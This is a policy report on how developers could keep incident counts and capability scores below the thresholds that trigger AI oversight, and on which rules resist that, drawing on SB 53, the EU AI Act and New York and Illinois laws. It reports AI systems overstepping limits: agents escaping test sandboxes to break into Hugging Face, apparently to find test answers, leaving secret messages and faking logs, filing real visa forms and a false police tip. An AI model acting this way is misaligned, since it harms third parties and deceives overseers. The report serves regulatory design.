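# How AI developers can avoid the incident counts and capability tests that trigger oversight, and which rules resist it

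## What is a tripwire rule, and which parts of it does a developer control?

Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Many of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy that commits them to stronger safeguards once a model reaches some level of dangerous ability. Governments have also begun to pass incident laws, which require developers to tell the authorities about events that the law treats as safety failures. Both are usually tripwire rules, meaning that a stated consequence follows when a measured quantity reaches a set level.

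Under most of these rules, the developer produces the number that is compared with the threshold. Its staff run the tests, notice the incidents, and decide when they know enough to call something an incident. A number below the threshold may therefore mean that the risk is low, or only that the developer measured it in a favorable way. In this report, gaming means staying below a threshold by changing the measurement or its timing without reducing the risk, whether or not that breaks a law. How much a developer can game a rule depends on which parts of the rule it controls.

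### Six parts, two formulas

Suppose a state agency inspects any developer that has three or more serious incidents within 90 days, and developers must report each incident to the agency within 15 days of discovering it. No AI law works quite like this. The measured quantity is the number of incidents, the threshold is three, and the window is the last 90 days. The reporting clock is 15 days, starting at discovery, and the consequence is an inspection. The counting rule determines which events count, how severe they must be, and when several events count as one.

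The way incidents are counted can determine whether a developer is inspected. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. The episode could count as twenty incidents, as one, or, because no harm followed, as none. With a threshold of three, only the count of twenty would trigger an inspection.

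Rules that count events all reduce to one condition:

Oversight escalates if N(W) ≥ k

N(W) is the number of events in window W that satisfy the counting rule, and k is the threshold. Rules that rest on a test of dangerous capabilities have a simpler one:

Oversight escalates if S ≥ t

S is the model's score, and t is the score that triggers the consequence. The rule still has the same six parts, though some are harder to see. The counting rule now determines which tasks go into the score and whether the developer reports the best of several attempts or the average. The window becomes the testing schedule, which covers the versions of the model the developer tests and how often.

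N and S are only proxies, and both can be low for reasons unrelated to safety. N counts only the incidents that somebody found and classified. S depends on both the model and elicitation, which is the effort made during a test to bring out what the model can do, through tools, prompting, training and computing time.

### Who sets each part

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, contains both kinds of rule. Under its reporting section, in the copy on the legal research site Counsel Stack, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The starting event matters as much as the number of days. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill described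 the 15 days as running from the incident itself. On that wording, a report on an incident that nobody noticed for a month would already be late, but under the statute the 15 days would start only when the developer discovered the incident.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but it lets them set the thresholds themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the requirement that the framework describe "thresholds used by the large frontier developer". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly lets companies that sign it define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

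| Part of the rule | Company safety framework | State incident law (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Developer chooses the tests and produces the scores | Legislature chooses the type of event; developer usually finds it |
| Counting rule | Developer | Legislature writes the definition; developer applies it first |
| Threshold | Developer | Legislature: one qualifying event |
| Window | Developer, through its testing schedule | None, since one event is enough |
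| Clock | Developer | Legislature sets the time allowed; developer's discovery starts it |
| Consequence | Developer writes it and carries it out | Legislature requires a report; officials decide what follows |

Nearly every entry in the left-hand column is "developer", but company policies differ in what they cover. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, nine set capability thresholds, nine dealt with when or how often to run evaluations, and only seven covered full elicitation. Even when a model has plainly reached t, the developer often has a further judgement to make. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, describes two thresholds in sequence. A model first crosses a capability threshold, and the developer then decides whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough to deploy the model or train it further.

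In the right-hand column, the developer's control is narrower but comes early, when incidents are discovered and first classified. That control is incomplete because members of the public can also report incidents to California's emergency office.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this division of labour. It argues that companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and empowers government bodies to check their claims. California may change this division. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations, which are not law. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they would have the state set baseline standards instead of the companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and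 deployment.

### Why anyone would want such a rule

Holden Karnofsky, a former visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the fullest early case for tripwires in AI. He dates the first major discussion of the practice to late 2023, when companies began publishing frameworks, and he did not start it himself. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

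*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) starts from a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. Its running example of X is the ability to advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.

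Much of the promise's appeal is that people who disagree about the future can all sign it. People who expect the capability soon also expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away or impossible expect to pay for some testing and not much else. The promise also helps a company plan. Some of the safeguards are hard to build, and nobody yet knew how to make a model reliably refuse dangerous requests or how to protect its weights (its trained parameters) from a determined state. A company that can forecast roughly when it will reach the capability knows when those safeguards have to be ready. Models without the capability carry no extra burden. The Frontier Model Forum gives much the same reason for the if-then form, which is that it avoids paying for safeguards too early or installing them too late.

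Three months later Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed that each tripwire should rest on a plausible threat and concern a capability that might emerge fairly soon. The necessary safeguards should be difficult to put in place, because a company can adopt easy ones straight away. The threat should carry either a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. The tripwire's wording should be exact enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run. He offered six candidates, covering chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and the automation of AI research.

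Karnofsky wrote that a model that seems to lack a capability might show it with different prompting, further training or better tools. He proposed having skilled people try hard to bring the capability out, and leaving a buffer by requiring safeguards once tests suggest that the capability is near. But the December paper explicitly sets aside enforcement, transparency and accountability. The September paper leaves the question of whether developers run their tests correctly and interpret the results reasonably as a separate matter for outside auditors and eventually regulators. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities.

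A developer that accepts a tripwire rule while the threshold, t, is far away gives up almost nothing at first. The whole burden arrives at once, when the developer's own test returns t instead of a result slightly below it. This delay makes the rule easy to accept, but it also creates the temptation to keep the result below t.

### One event or several

Karnofsky thought tripwire capabilities were poorly suited to risks that build up over many smaller incidents. AI law hardly uses incident counts, though they seem a natural fit for such risks. Most AI incident laws in force require a report after a single qualifying event. SB 53 does, and Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, treat the EU's AI Act as working incident by incident too. A draft federal bill that Anthropic has promoted also relies on a single finding. According to Tom's Hardware's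 *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, an independent evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, and a federal judge would then decide whether to halt the model's release. Rules that escalate on a count are mostly proposals or come from other industries, such as the US nuclear regulator's scheme for stepping up reactor inspections.

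A single-event rule is the count formula with k = 1. A developer gains nothing by spreading incidents over two quarters or grouping three into one, because one incident is enough to trigger the rule. The count stays below the threshold only if it is zero, so any attempt to avoid the trigger would focus on whether an event meets the definition and when the developer discovers it. With k = 3, the time window and the rules for grouping events also matter. Counting incidents can reveal patterns that single-event rules miss, but it also gives the developer more ways to interfere with the result.

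Gomez and Machado want more attention to patterns because some harms, such as large-scale manipulation, show up only across many events, each too small to report. They suggest rules for grouping related incidents and judging their severity together. They also describe triggers for incidents that become more frequent, which would need data from several developers at once, and therefore shared definitions and agreements to exchange data. The full paper, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), sorts incidents into those that need international coordination, those that merit an alert, and those that need no international response. Grouping causes a problem when combined with a count threshold, because treating five small events as one larger one raises the severity but lowers the count. The same decision can therefore meet a severity threshold and keep the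 count below its threshold.

### Gaming and its look-alikes

Suppose an invented rule has a fixed window, and inspectors arrive after three incidents in a calendar quarter. A developer has had two incidents by mid-March, and its final report for the quarter still shows two. That could happen in at least five ways.

- Gaming. On 28 March an AI agent escapes its test environment. The staff know what happened, but they put off the meeting that would formally declare an incident until 2 April, so that it falls in the next quarter.
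- Real risk reduction. After the second incident the developer cuts its agents off from the internet, and there is no third.
- Honest error. A third incident occurs, but a fault in the monitoring software drops the record and nobody knows.
- False reporting. The staff record a third incident in March and then sign a statement that there were two.
- A gap in the rule. A third event occurs during internal testing, and the rule covers only products already on the market. Nobody arranged this.

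The regulator receives the same figure in each case. Telling the cases apart requires evidence about how the figure came about, such as who knew what on 28 March and why the meeting moved.

The boundaries are not always clear. False reporting is also gaming when its purpose is to stay under the threshold, but unlike the postponed meeting, it involves a statement that someone can prove untrue. A gap in a rule becomes gaming if the developer moves risky work into internal testing because incidents there do not count. Without evidence of such a move, it is fairer to conclude that the rule was badly drafted. In the best-known case so far, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident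 Reporting Regimes* (2026) treats this as a weakness of the reporting regime. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

### When gaming pays

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. People under pressure to change a number will look for the easiest way to change it, which may not affect what the number was supposed to measure.

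How strong the pressure is depends on a few costs. Let O be what the extra oversight would cost the developer in delay, staff time and lost sales. Let g be the cost of gaming, p the chance that someone catches it, and F the penalty. A developer that gets caught pays the penalty and, let us assume, gets the oversight anyway. Gaming is then cheaper than accepting the oversight when

g + p(F + O) < O

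In an invented example, oversight would cost a developer $10 million, gaming the rule costs $200,000, and the chance of being caught is one in ten. If a developer who is caught must pay for oversight as well as the penalty, the penalty would have to exceed $88 million for honesty to be cheaper. If the chance of being caught rises to one in two, the threshold falls to $9.6 million. On these assumptions, a regulator gains a great deal from better detection, and a large fine that is rarely imposed does little to deter gaming.

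The developer can also reduce the risk itself. A purely self-interested company will do this if it costs less than either side of the inequality, and tripwire rules are meant to encourage that choice. The inequality leaves out reputation, conscience and the chance that an employee will talk to a journalist. It describes an incentive to game the rule, which isn't evidence that any company did so.

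For incident reports in California, O is probably small now. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from the state's public records law, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences they will have. A company that avoids filing a report is spared some paperwork and official attention but risks a civil penalty. Newsom's recommendations would expand incident reporting and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. If a report could lead to a shutdown, O would be far larger, and the developer would still be the first to decide whether an event counts as an incident.

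## How does the definition of an incident decide the count?

Suppose again that inspectors arrive whenever a developer has three incidents in a calendar quarter. This developer has four a quarter on average, and they occur independently, so the number in any one quarter follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of unconnected events. The chance that the rule fires is the chance of three or more:

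P(N ≥ 3) = 1 − e^(−4) × (1 + 4 + 4²/2) ≈ 0.76

Now suppose the developer's staff grade 30% of the incidents as too minor to count. The average falls to 2.8, and the rule triggers an inspection in about 53% of quarters. If they also exclude 25% of the remaining incidents because they happened during testing, the average falls to 2.1 and the chance of an inspection each quarter to about 35%. The same formula works each time because removing events at random from a Poisson count leaves a Poisson count with a smaller average. Together, the two exclusions increase the average wait for the first inspection from about 1.3 quarters to 2.9.

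The models are as dangerous as before, yet nobody has lied about an incident, and both decisions may even be correct under the rule.

### What California and the EU count

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds:

- Weight theft. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
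- Catastrophic harm. A "catastrophic risk" materializes and harm results.
- Loss of control. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out does not count.

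A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share value does not count as property damage. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and reporting is optional for smaller models.

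Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The European definition covers smaller harms than California's. If an AI system wrecked a factory's equipment without hurting anyone, the damage might well be serious enough to count in the EU, but in California it would generally have to exceed a billion dollars. Both definitions mostly apply only after harm has occurred. In California, only the deception clause can apply earlier, and in Europe, breaches of fundamental rights are a partial exception.

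### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined how criteria of this kind work on real events. They wrote a set of their own for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, and ran ten documented incidents through it. An assessor takes the criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause, and how confident is the assessor?
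2. Does an existing exclusion, such as one for military use, put the incident out of scope?
3. Is it a type that escalates at once, whatever the harm? The types are help with mass-casualty weapons, stolen weights and loss of developer control.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents within a set period? If so, the assessor judges the group as a whole.
5. What category of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
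6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

Each incident ends as "escalate", "alert" (worth sharing information about or offering help with) or "discard".

| Incident | Outcome | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked group uses Anthropic's Claude Code for cyber-espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
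| Users of the chatbot Grok create sexualized deepfakes, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate | Grouping, then severity |
| Researchers get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate | Grouping, then severity |
| AI coding agent publicly targets a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
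| Indian authorities disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard | Military use out of scope |
| OpenAI allegedly does not alert authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-written fake news | Escalate | Grouping, spread across borders, irreversibility |
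| Network of more than 280 websites plants Russian disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Grouping, spread across borders, irreversibility |

Of the five escalations, only the espionage campaign escalated as a single event. The other four depended on grouping incidents together, so a rule that judged every incident alone could have missed them.

Gomez and colleagues draw on these cases to identify four design patterns that lead rules to miss incidents. Some rules apply only after harm is confirmed, even when the danger warrants earlier action, and some treat each incident in isolation. Others set legal thresholds that nobody can test in practice, or are written for distinct events when the harm is continuous.

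The experiment covers only ten incidents, which the researchers chose themselves. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide some of them differently. They also judged the incidents by their own criteria, not by those in SB 53 or the AI Act. Their conclusions about those two laws come from reading the wording as it stood in April 2026.

### Where events drop out

If a rule counts only events that cause harm, an incident can go uncounted even when the developer is honest. When thieves copy a model's weights or a user gets help with a pathogen, any resulting harm happens outside the company's systems. Doctors or police may see the injury, but they can't see what the model did. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry", and add that the developers who do see the danger have the least institutional incentive to report it. International health rules address a similar problem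 by requiring countries to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

The paper says SB 53's weight-theft clause requires "death, bodily injury, or property damage". That wording matches the law's whistleblower chapter, where the definition helps determine which employees have protection. The reporting chapter leaves out property damage. If stolen weights led only to financial losses, the weight-theft clause would not require a report, so the reporting duty is even narrower than the paper suggests.

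Grading an incident's severity leaves more room for judgement. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are exact but very high. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, which would reach neither. In Europe, "serious harm to a person's health" comes with no scale that a developer could apply to its own data. Anyone applying Europe's fundamental-rights clause must first work out which obligations it covers and what a breach of each would look like in a company's logs.

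The paper's own grading shows how much the result depends on the assessor. Under the scale's written descriptions, the deepfakes and the psychological harm each scored 3 in several categories but did not reach level 4 in any, and the scale has no way to combine categories. Yet the paper records both as escalated, on the ground that the combined harm was severe. A company that applied the written descriptions literally could have reached the opposite result without misstating any facts.

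A developer can also dispute that its AI caused the harm. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the AI, and for one conversation among millions that may be impossible to determine. In the ricin case, for example, the accused already had some knowledge of toxicology. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, and harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. The exceptions for public information and other software are sensible, since otherwise a developer would be responsible for facts found in any library book. But the developer has the conversation logs and will usually be the first to argue that an exception applies. The EU's definition covers harm that an AI system leads to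 "directly or indirectly", which leaves less room for dispute about causation.

Merging related events into one incident lowers the count but raises that incident's severity, so a developer facing a severity threshold would want to count them separately. SB 53 measures catastrophic risk by "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. The AI Act mentions harm spreading "at scale across the value chain", but Gomez and colleagues find no mechanism in it for detecting patterns. EU financial regulation, by contrast, requires firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

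Some harms don't divide into incidents. According to OpenAI figures cited in the paper, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This harm has no start or end date, so a rule that counts it as an incident stays triggered permanently, and a rule that excludes it never responds to it. The paper suggests watching for abnormal changes in the rate instead.

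California's exclusions for testing and internal use are narrower than press accounts of the law suggest. The exclusion for evaluations appears only in the deception clause. The section reproduced by Counsel Stack requires the state's reporting form to include a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a frontier model, which would make little sense if internal incidents never counted. Separately, a developer doesn't have to report incidents involving a model too small to count as a frontier model, though the law encourages it to. At a California legislative hearing in August 2026, Anthropic's Kyla Guru said that one of the models in her company's recent security incidents was not a frontier model.

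An older California rule left this kind of sorting to companies. For years the state's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report "disengagements", meaning occasions when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take over. Routine takeovers did not count, and each company decided which ones were routine. Google's first report, covering September 2014 to November 2015, listed 341 disengagements. Google noted that its cars left self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for reasons it considered unrelated to safety. It replayed takeovers in a simulator to judge what would have happened without them. The method was reasonable and is not evidence of gaming, but nobody could check the sorting from the published total. The rule also discouraged caution, because a company that told its drivers to take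 over early would tend to report more disengagements.

All these choices concern events that somebody has noticed. The simplest way for a developer to keep its count low is not to look for incidents, which doesn't require bad intent. Guru's testimony, in the transcript published as CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), gives an example. Anthropic had counted no incidents of this kind until OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs. It found three cases in which a test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake and Anthropic's models had got into the systems of real organizations.

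SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but it doesn't specify how hard they must look. If staff in the Poisson example notice only half of the incidents that would still have counted, the average count falls from 2.1 to 1.05, and the rule fires about 9% of the time.

### The Hugging Face breach as a legal case

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off, when the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the test answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and wrote about it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing and disclosed its part several days later. KQED noted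 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures at that point, and that the lack of disclosures from other developers did not show that they had had no failures. Within days, Anthropic disclosed its three cases and Meta disclosed a similar breakout, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

At the hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state had received any reports through its new SB 53 portal. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, gave no number but said that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold". He had testified earlier that what was known about the recent incidents came from voluntary public disclosure, not from a legal duty to report. OpenAI's witness,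 John Lindsay, said he could not yet give a legal classification because the company was still finishing its investigation.

Snow did not identify the words in the law that led to this result, but most of it follows from the definition. The loss-of-control clause describes the event best, but it requires death or bodily injury, and no injury is known. The weight-theft clause has the same requirement and concerns access to a frontier model's weights, which wasn't what happened at Hugging Face. The event partly fits the catastrophic-harm clause, which covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but nothing suggests that the damage approached the required 50 serious injuries or $1 billion. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that those figures applied to loss of control too. The text of that clause requires only a single injury, but the difference doesn't matter here because none is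 known.

The deception clause is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require an injury. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the news site Mission Local, that outside investigators found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. That finding came out in late August, after Snow had testified.

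KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. But the law's wording excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Whether the incident counts would then depend on whether the faked logs demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". That phrase has no numerical threshold, so a lawyer could argue either side. The developer has to make the judgement first, and if it decides that they did, it has 15 days to report the incident.

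The injury requirement was a drafting choice. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that amendments to the bill added the words "death or bodily injury" to the clauses on weight theft and loss of control. A spokesperson for the emergency office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

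On this evidence, the breach fell into a gap in the law, and no source shows that OpenAI deliberately exploited that gap or ran the test internally to avoid a report. The company made its role public although it had no duty to do so. The evidence is limited, because the outside investigators examined only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded to earlier warnings. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation.

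On 21 August OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. According to The Next Web, the request would mainly require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents while the models are still in training or evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI proposed to define a serious incident as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

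This would close much of the gap. Because the definition says "could," an incident would count even if nobody was injured, and a duty to monitor would make it harder for developers to keep their counts low by not looking. But the definition is still narrow. An agent that deleted another company's data without reading anything confidential might not meet it. The model that filed visa applications through the State Department's public website would not meet it either, since it bypassed no security controls. A day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That escape would count only if it exposed somebody's confidential information.

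The proposal might also help OpenAI commercially. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, said the extra staff and monitoring would burden smaller developers more and could protect established companies from competition (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He still thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies often could not absorb compliance costs that large ones could.

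OpenAI made the request near the end of California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor its models during training if the amendments failed.

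## How can the timing of discovery, repair and reporting keep a count low?

Suppose a rule triggers an inspection after three incidents in a calendar quarter, and a developer has four, on days 70, 80, 85 and 88 of the year. All four fall within the first quarter, which ends on day 90, and nobody disputes that they qualify as incidents. The developer can still finish the quarter with a count of two, or even zero, if the rule uses a date other than the one on which each incident happened.

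An incident has up to four dates: when it happens, when the developer discovers it, when the developer reports it, and when the developer repairs the problem and closes the file. A developer can change the first date only by falsifying its records. The other three depend partly on the developer's decisions, so a rule that relies on any of them gives the developer some control over the count.

### When a developer "discovers" an incident

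SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but the definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) don't include "discover". Suppose an AI agent breaks out of its test environment on day 85 and the monitoring software logs it. An engineer reads the log on day 87, and on day 95 the company's lawyers conclude that the escape meets the legal definition. The report is due on day 102 if discovery happens when the engineer reads the log. If it happens when the lawyers reach their conclusion, the report is due on day 110, and a slower legal review would delay the deadline further.

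The later date has some support in the law's wording, which refers to discovering "the critical safety incident", a legal category. In August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, its witness told California legislators that the company could not yet classify the event. By then, a 15-day deadline would already have passed on the engineer's reading, while on the lawyers' reading the 15 days would not have started.

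Some rules explicitly count the reporting deadline from when the company itself concludes that an incident is serious enough to report. Under US securities rules, as CNA explains, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. The securities regulator tells companies not to delay that determination unreasonably, but they can argue about what is reasonable.

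New York and Illinois have tried to base the reporting deadline on what the developer knows. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models similar to SB 53, allows 72 hours from a determination that an incident has occurred or from learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes both conditions. Because they are joined by "or", a developer might argue that it can choose the later date, although the second condition would then have little effect. The National Law Review's summary of Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, mentions only the second condition, which would avoid this problem.

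| Rule | Time allowed | What starts the clock | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovering the incident ("discover" has no definition) | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 1 January 2027 |
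| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 1 January 2027, though many of the Act's duties begin in 2028 |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | The AI Act duties behind the code have applied since 2 August 2025 |

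The facts test stops a developer from delaying a deadline by postponing a meeting. However, New York keeps the older wording for its shortest deadline, which is 24 hours. That deadline applies once the developer "discovers" that an incident poses an imminent risk, according to the text reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

Every time limit in the table starts only after somebody at the company learns something. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police in Philadelphia shows how much time can pass before that happens. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On a site that collects information about unsolved murders, it filled in a form claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. The tip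 was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators.

According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and notified the department on 7 October. The notice came 81 days after the tip, and 72 of those days passed before discovery. A company that reported an incident nine days after discovering it would meet California's 15-day deadline but miss New York's three-day deadline. Neither law would have covered the tip, which injured nobody and was far from catastrophic. The police called the delay "in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable, but a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't limit how long detection takes.

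An earlier incident took even longer to discover. Anthropic's July review found three break-ins but missed a batch of test logs. The company found those logs in August while gathering material for METR, which was investigating the incidents. They contained a fourth break-in, which SecurityWeek dates to January 2026, so at least six months had passed before anyone at Anthropic knew. An incomplete review is not the same as concealment, and Anthropic disclosed the result. But a developer that wanted a low count could get the same delay by rarely reading its logs.

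The risk of a lawsuit or prosecution also gives a company a reason to keep a discovery date vague, even if the date doesn't affect an incident count. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show when the company discovered a failure and what its engineers knew at the time, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor.

### Holding back a report

Now suppose the developer discovers each of the four incidents on the day it happens and has 15 days to report it, and the rule counts each incident in the quarter in which it is reported. The developer reports the first two promptly, on days 75 and 84. The reports on the other two are due on days 100 and 103, so it can file them in the next quarter, on days 93 and 96, without missing a deadline. Each quarter then has two reports, too few to trigger an inspection.

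With a 72-hour deadline, the developer would have to report the day-85 incident by day 88. That would be the third report of the quarter and would trigger an inspection. The developer could still delay reporting the day-88 incident until day 91, in the next quarter. The shorter deadline therefore means that a developer can lawfully move only incidents from the last three days of the quarter, rather than the last 15.

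The two postponed reports count toward the second quarter, so one new report would bring that quarter's count to three. A developer with four incidents every quarter could not keep postponing reports, because its backlog would grow by two each quarter until it missed the deadlines. But a developer that usually has one incident per quarter could keep hiding an occasional bad quarter this way indefinitely.

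A developer can lower a quarter's count by checking it first and then choosing which reports to hold until the next quarter. Delaying every report by the same ten days would not lower the count on average, because it would only shift the quarter by ten days. Selective holding should make reporting delays longer towards the end of a quarter, especially when the count is already at two. To detect this pattern, the agency would need the date of discovery as well as the date of the report.

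California's reporting form doesn't have to include the discovery date. The provision on Counsel Stack requires the form to cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Unless the developer gives the discovery date in the description, the state can't tell from the form whether the report met the 15-day deadline. Outsiders get even less information. CalMatters (2025) reports that officials will share incident reports with legislators and the governor, possibly after redacting what companies call trade secrets.

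A developer can also report on time but say little. California and New York let a developer amend its report when it learns more, but neither requires it to. So a severity grade could permanently reflect only what the company knew in the first few days. Under the EU code, signatories should send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and then a final report.

Missing a reporting deadline altogether may also be cheap. In Illinois, a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the first section's invented example, oversight would cost $10 million and gaming the rule $200,000. With a $1 million penalty, complying honestly is cheaper only if the chance of being caught exceeds about 89%.

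Car makers have had deadlines like these for longer than AI developers. Since 2021, a standing order from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems. The deadline runs from when the company has "notice" of the crash. This is a much firmer starting point than California's, because notice includes information from any source, such as a news story or a customer complaint, even if the company hasn't verified it.

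In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into numerous Tesla reports about crashes that had occurred several months or more earlier. The agency's reporting order had required Tesla to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. Tesla sent many of the reports in a single batch and the others over time. It told NHTSA that a fault in its data collection had caused the delay and that it had fixed it.

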